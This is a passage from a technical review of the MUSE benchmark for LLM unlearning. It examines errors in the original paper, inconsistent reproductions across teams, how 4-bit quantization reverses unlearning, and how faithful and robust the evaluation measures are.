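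The curves can be informative only about the four regularized variants, because GA and plain NPO have no utility left to lose in the main results. For the regularized variants, quadrupling the forget set at a fixed batch size also roughly quadruples the number of weight updates per pass, all at the same learning rate. Some of the damage may come from the extra updates, and a smaller learning rate or an earlier stop might have reduced it. The experiment did not separate the effect of the updates from that of the forget set's size. Anyone who deployed the methods with these settings would still have seen the damage.

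### Claims that the table does not support

According to the abstracts of both the original paper and the 2025 conference version, only one algorithm avoids severe privacy leakage. The abstracts don't name it, but the only candidate in the table is GA on News, at +5.2. The next smallest value on News is plain NPO's +24.4, and on Books no method gets closer to zero than −24.3. GA's score on News is still just outside the accepted band, and GA also left the model unusable.

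GA does not repeat the result on Books, where its PrivLeak is −25.0. If the membership test on the collapsed model is no better than chance there too, the retrained Books model must have an AUC of about 0.67. The test would then partly separate the forget texts from the hold-out texts even on a model trained on neither.

The paper's treatment of task vectors is harder to explain. The introduction calls NPO and task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorization and says that both sharply reduce utility. In the table, the task vector barely lowers VerbMem, from 58.4 to 57.2 on News and from 99.8 to 99.7 on Books, and utility barely changes either. Subtracting a larger multiple of the vector might have had more effect. The introduction also says that task vectors struggle with large and successive requests, but the paper reports no such run for them.

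The results section states that every method reduces utility by between 24.2% and 100%, but several methods fall outside that range in the table, which measures the change against the retrained model. On News, NPO with KLR loses 17.4% and GA with KLR loses 18.5%, while the task vector gains 1.5%. On Books, WHP and the task vector each lose less than 15%. The results section also lists GA with GDR and NPO with GDR among the methods that lose all utility, although they score 27.3 and 40.5 on News, and it omits plain NPO, which does score zero.

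The paper also contains smaller errors. According to the text, GA raises the AUC above 0.7, but its PrivLeak of +5.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.49. The table labels WHP's +109.6 on News as under-unlearning, but a large positive value indicates over-unlearning.

The most serious problem is with the stopping rule, which affects every other score. On Books, the target model starts with a utility of 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5. Under the stated rule, each method should stop after one pass unless it first raises utility by more than seven points. Yet the appendix lists GA with KLR as stopping after the fifth pass and NPO with KLR after the fourth. KLR keeps a model's predictions close to the target's, so it is unlikely to produce such a gain.

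News has a similar problem. The target starts only 0.2 points above the threshold, yet GA with KLR, NPO with KLR and NPO with GDR all ran for the full ten passes and ended 10 to 15 points below it. Under the rule, all three would have had to stay above 55.0 for nine passes and then drop at the tenth. Perhaps Shi, Lee and colleagues used different utility measurements when they chose the checkpoints, or applied a looser rule than the one they describe. Either way, readers cannot reproduce the choice from the published numbers, and anyone repeating the experiment should record the scores after every pass. The released code makes this possible for seven of the eight methods (all but WHP), since it includes their scripts and saves a series of intermediate models.

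These errors don't change the paper's main conclusion, which rests on the fact that no method in the table as printed comes close to the retrained model on all four scores for either corpus. But that conclusion applies to one group of settings, and a method that failed in MUSE's configuration might do better in another. On TOFU, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO's results depended on how much weight they gave to the retained data. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse again.

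Shi, Lee and colleagues concluded that the unlearning methods of 2024 were not ready for deployment. They worried that readers would take this as a case against unlearning, and wrote in the appendix that they meant it as "a call for better algorithms" in a young field.

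## Whether a good MUSE score shows that the text is gone

Since 2024, researchers have published MUSE scores that look much better than most of the original ones. Different teams have obtained very different results for the same method, so an evaluator should repeat the run before taking a good score as evidence that a text is gone.

### Repeating the run

The best privacy score in the MUSE paper was GA's PrivLeak of +5.2 on News. The OpenUnlearning project got +52.1 when it ran GA on the same corpus. Both teams used the same learning rate and batch size, but Shi, Lee and colleagues stopped GA after one pass over the forget set, while OpenUnlearning ran it for ten passes.

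Three other papers have published a figure for this test. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang whose group introduced NPO) reports +40.4, *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reports +36.5, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports +5.2. GA reduced utility to zero in all five runs, and nothing keeps the membership scores of such a broken model stable. On Books, the OpenUnlearning run produced a PrivLeak of −0.7, well inside MUSE's accepted band, although the model had no utility.

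Methods that leave the model working vary too. These are three results for NPO with KLR on News:

| Run | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE paper | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16.6 | 36.6 | −94.0 | 33.3 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 6.3 | 51.8 | +87.0 | 44.4 |

In the third run, PrivLeak has the opposite sign, which points to over-unlearning rather than under-unlearning. KnowMem and utility are close to their original values, so anyone who compared only those two would think the result had been reproduced.

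Part of the trouble is that the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO use different formulas, as Dorna and colleagues point out. According to the OpenUnlearning maintainers, the MUSE version departs from the NPO paper, so their package uses the paper's formula for both benchmarks. Their NPO also trains on retained text, so the nearest comparison in the MUSE paper is NPO with GDR. On News, the OpenUnlearning version left VerbMem at 35 and PrivLeak at −86.0, while the MUSE paper reports 1.2 and +105.8. The formula may not account for the whole gap, since the maintainers also warn that the same settings can give different results on a different number of graphics processors.

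Even the reference models need rescoring, because their scores can differ between papers. On News, Mishra and Mehreen report a VerbMem of 42.2 for the target model, compared with 58.4 in the MUSE paper. The memorization and utility scores that OpenUnlearning and Di Gennaro and colleagues report for the News target and retrained models are all within three points of the MUSE paper's. On Books, both report a KnowMem of 47 for the target model, compared with 59.4 in the MUSE paper, and a utility of 69 for the retrained model, compared with 74.5. These newer figures would remove an oddity in the original experiment, where the Books target model had lower utility than the retrained model before any unlearning. They also affect how a new method is judged, since a utility of 65 is 94% of the retrained model's by the newer figure and 87% by the older one.

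### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantize a model before they deploy it, because a 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. The simplest technique rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. For a block of weights stored with N bits, the spacing is

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8, so that the step between quantized values is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning lowers one weight from 0.234 to 0.224, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits, and quantization erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to 0.23125 and 0.225, so most of the change survives.

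Real updates are much smaller than this one. Mishra and Mehreen compared the weights of a News model before and after unlearning with GA and GDR. About 83% of the weights were identical, and the average change was 0.00003. With a single step size for the whole model, the 4-bit step was 0.27, roughly 9,000 times the average change. When they set the step separately for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights still rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

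Zhang and colleagues were the first to show how quantization affects MUSE scores. They report that after unlearning with GA and KLR on Books, the model retained 13% of its original knowledge at full precision and about 89% after 4-bit quantization. These percentages correspond to the model's VerbMem score divided by the target model's score at the same precision (13.0 out of 99.8, then 75.6 out of 85.3). Before quantization, the unlearned model recited no more of the novels than the retrained model, which had never seen them and scores 14.3. Another table in the same paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for what appears to be the same full-precision model, but quantization undoes most of the unlearning with either figure.

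Across all the methods with a regularizer, the average rose from 21% to 83%. NPO with GDR on News went from a PrivLeak of +107.2 to −99.8, so a model that had over-unlearned the articles now revealed that it had trained on them as readily as the original target did. AWQ and GPTQ, which are more sophisticated quantization techniques, gave similar results, while 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. Utility often improved at 4 bits. For GA with KLR on Books, it rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized target's 50.5. A rise in utility after quantization is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has reverted to its state before unlearning.

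Zhang and colleagues blamed the small learning rates that protect utility. Their remedy, SURE, uses a rate 5 to 20 times MUSE's and updates only the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the forget set. With SURE, GA with KLR had a VerbMem of 16.4 on Books at 4 bits, close to the quantized retrained model's 13.6. But the larger updates could do damage that MUSE doesn't measure. Adding SURE to GA with GDR raised MUSE's utility score from 44.2 to 49.3, while scores fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 6.7 to zero on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

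The 2026 attempts to solve the problem have had mixed success. QUAIL penalizes the model when its logits (the raw scores behind its word probabilities) for forget text stay too close to the target model's. Mishra and Mehreen's News results don't support their claim that this makes forgetting survive quantization. At 4 bits, the ten settings they tried with the penalty have VerbMem scores from 24.2 to 37.0, compared with 24.4 for the same method without the penalty and 36.2 for the quantized target. The setting they single out for its near-zero PrivLeak has a PrivLeak of −99.8 once quantized.

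Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, did better. During training, they simulate rounding on the weights most sensitive to it, and they update only the layers that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. With GA and KLR on News, their 4-bit model scores 22.2 on VerbMem, 33.0 on KnowMem and 38.9 on utility. These three scores are fairly close to the 4-bit retrained model's 18.5, 36.0 and 46.5.

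Di Gennaro and colleagues built their method, MASC (Margin Self-Correction), mainly for speed. For each token of a forget text, MASC compares the token's logit with those of the model's strongest alternatives and lowers it only while it dominates them. On Books, a token passes once its probability is at most half of the combined probability of the token and its ten strongest alternatives. Training stops when, on average, no more than 10% of the tokens in a small sample of passages fail.

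Under this rule, if 90 of a passage's next 100 tokens pass, the probability that the model reproduces all 100 is at most 0.5⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. However, the stopping rule uses an average over 8 to 16 passages, so some passages in the forget set may not meet the condition. The bound also does not cover paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge. MASC took 65 seconds on Books, compared with 43 minutes for NPO with KLR on the same processor.

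Their memorization scores at full precision and at 4 bits are as follows, with utility at full precision only, since they don't report it after quantization:

| Corpus | Model | VerbMem | VerbMem, 4-bit | KnowMem | KnowMem, 4-bit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Target | 57.3 | 46.4 | 66.5 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| News | Retrained | 20.3 | 20.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 55.3 |
| News | MASC | 1.1 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 23.1 |
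| Books | Target | 99.7 | 94.0 | 47.1 | 38.1 | 69.1 |
| Books | Retrained | 14.5 | 14.0 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 68.7 |
| Books | MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 65.3 |

MASC's forgetting largely persists in this test. On Books, by contrast, VerbMem rose from 0.0 to 71.3 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. MASC trains at ten times MUSE's learning rate, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. On News, though, MASC's low memorization scores come with a loss of more than half of the model's utility.

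### Testing the measures themselves

A score that reproduces and holds up under quantization can still measure the wrong thing. To test 12 measures of unlearning, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts in a forget set, presented in varied formats such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They defined a measure's faithfulness as the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

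They then tested robustness on models from a pool of about 400 produced by eight unlearning methods. They excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility or that the measure did not consider unlearned in the first place. Each remaining model went through two stress tests:

- **Quantization to 4 bits.** The robustness score is the measure's value before quantization divided by its value after, capped at 1. (The paper's text swaps "before" and "after", but only this order makes a higher score better.) If a memorization score doubles, robustness is 0.5.
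- **Relearning.** Both the unlearned model and a retrained one train briefly on the forget set. The robustness score is the retrained model's gain divided by the unlearned model's, again capped at 1. A low value means that the unlearned model picks the facts up suspiciously fast.

The table shows the two kinds of measure MUSE relies on and the overall winner. The last column combines the others using harmonic means.

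| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction Strength measures how much of a text the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 30 tokens of a 100-token passage, the score is 0.70. Min-K% Prob, a membership test, is slightly better at detecting whether a model has learned the facts, but its result for an unlearned model often changes after quantization. Dorna and colleagues therefore advise against relying on membership tests alone.

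These results come from TOFU and a model of 1 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to MUSE. ROUGE probably looks worse on TOFU than it would on KnowMem, because TOFU's answers are full sentences with incidental wording to match, while MUSE's are often only a word or two. But ROUGE's 0.93 for quantization looks too optimistic for VerbMem. VerbMem is also a ROUGE score, and it rose from 0.3 to 33.2 when Zhang and colleagues quantized a model unlearned on News using NPO with GDR. OpenUnlearning can compute Extraction Strength on MUSE's texts, so adding it to an evaluation takes little work.

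### Looking at the weights

All of these measures depend on a model's predictions. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look instead at how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its own weights. For each weight, they compute the gradient of the model's loss on a text, square it, and average over a collection of texts. A large value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect those texts. If F is the list of these values, then

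shift = ‖F before unlearning − F after unlearning‖ / ‖F before unlearning‖

They measure this shift on the forget set, on related text that the model should keep, and on general Wikipedia text. They then sort each result into the first of four classes that fits:

1. No-op: the shift is below 1.5% on all three.
2. Globally destructive: the Wikipedia shift is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
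3. Partially localized: the forget set shifts more than the related text.
4. Collateral dominant: the related text shifts at least as much as the forget set.

A study of 12 unlearning methods across four models and three benchmarks, including MUSE, found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model in very different ways. The same method could also fall into different classes on different models or benchmarks.

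Some methods fall near the boundary between two classes. On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text, shifted the forget set by 7.05% and the related text by 6.04%, so it counts as partially localized. A variant, Adaptive-RMU, shifted them by 6.43% and 6.62%, so it counts as collateral dominant. For each method, the 95% confidence intervals for the two shifts overlap, so the data do not clearly support the different labels.

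A small shift on MUSE can still mean that the text was removed. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that text a model has learned only shallowly may take very little change to remove. They put MUSE-News close to this case and Books somewhere in between, because the novels' passages all describe one fictional world. A "no-op" on News could therefore be a method that did nothing or one that removed the text with only a small change. They also caution that a large shift does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

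MUSE's retrained model could help tell these cases apart, since the shift between the target and the retrained model would show how much change to expect from real removal. But TRIAGE's experiments use four other models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-32B. Anyone who moves MUSE to a new model would need to check that the model learned the forget set before unlearning, because otherwise a "no-op" result is uninformative. Recent models may also have seen the BBC articles during pretraining, including the hold-out articles, and PrivLeak relies on the model not having seen those.

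### Criteria that papers leave out

Many recent papers report only some of MUSE's six criteria. Wang and colleagues report memorization and utility scores but not PrivLeak, so their close match to the retrained model covers three of the four scores that MUSE's script computes. Mishra and Mehreen report all four scores, but only for News. Di Gennaro and colleagues put PrivLeak in an appendix.

The understandable reasons for playing down privacy do not justify leaving PrivLeak out of a MUSE evaluation, because the benchmark supplies both the retrained model and the hold-out texts. Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy scores to tune methods because in practice nobody has the retrained model that the scores require. Di Gennaro and colleagues add that the scores are hard to interpret when a model collapses.

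The appendix table in the MASC paper shows how easily the score can go wrong. It marks PrivLeak as "lower is better", which taken literally would make the untouched target model the best on both corpora. It also gives the retrained model −4.7 on News and +8.2 on Books, although a retrained model compared with itself must score exactly zero. Presumably the reference AUC came from a different model or evaluation. The error on Books puts the retrained model outside MUSE's accepted band.

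None of these three papers tests larger or successive removal requests on MUSE. The "scale" in the title of Di Gennaro and colleagues' paper includes model size, which is different from MUSE's scalability. They ran MASC and SimNPO on TOFU with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that larger models kept more utility after unlearning, while forgetting scores stayed in a similar range.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly complete removal of the target knowledge on MUSE, with a loss of only 3.1% of utility. It summarizes forgetting in a single harmonic mean, called the knowledge removal degree. But the retrained model has a KnowMem of about 30 on either corpus, so nearly complete removal may mean that the method removed more knowledge than retraining does.

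On Books, MASC almost matches the retrained model's KnowMem and keeps 95% of its utility. But its VerbMem is 0.9, compared with 14.5 for the retrained model, and its PrivLeak of −48.9 is not much better than the target's −57.3. RMU, a method from 2024, arguably has the most balanced Books result in Di Gennaro and colleagues' tables. It scores 11.1 on VerbMem, 22.4 on KnowMem and 60.8 on utility, with a PrivLeak of −23.8, and its memorization scores don't rise when the model is quantized to 4 bits. In OpenUnlearning's run with default settings, however, RMU left VerbMem on Books at 79 and PrivLeak at −60.5.
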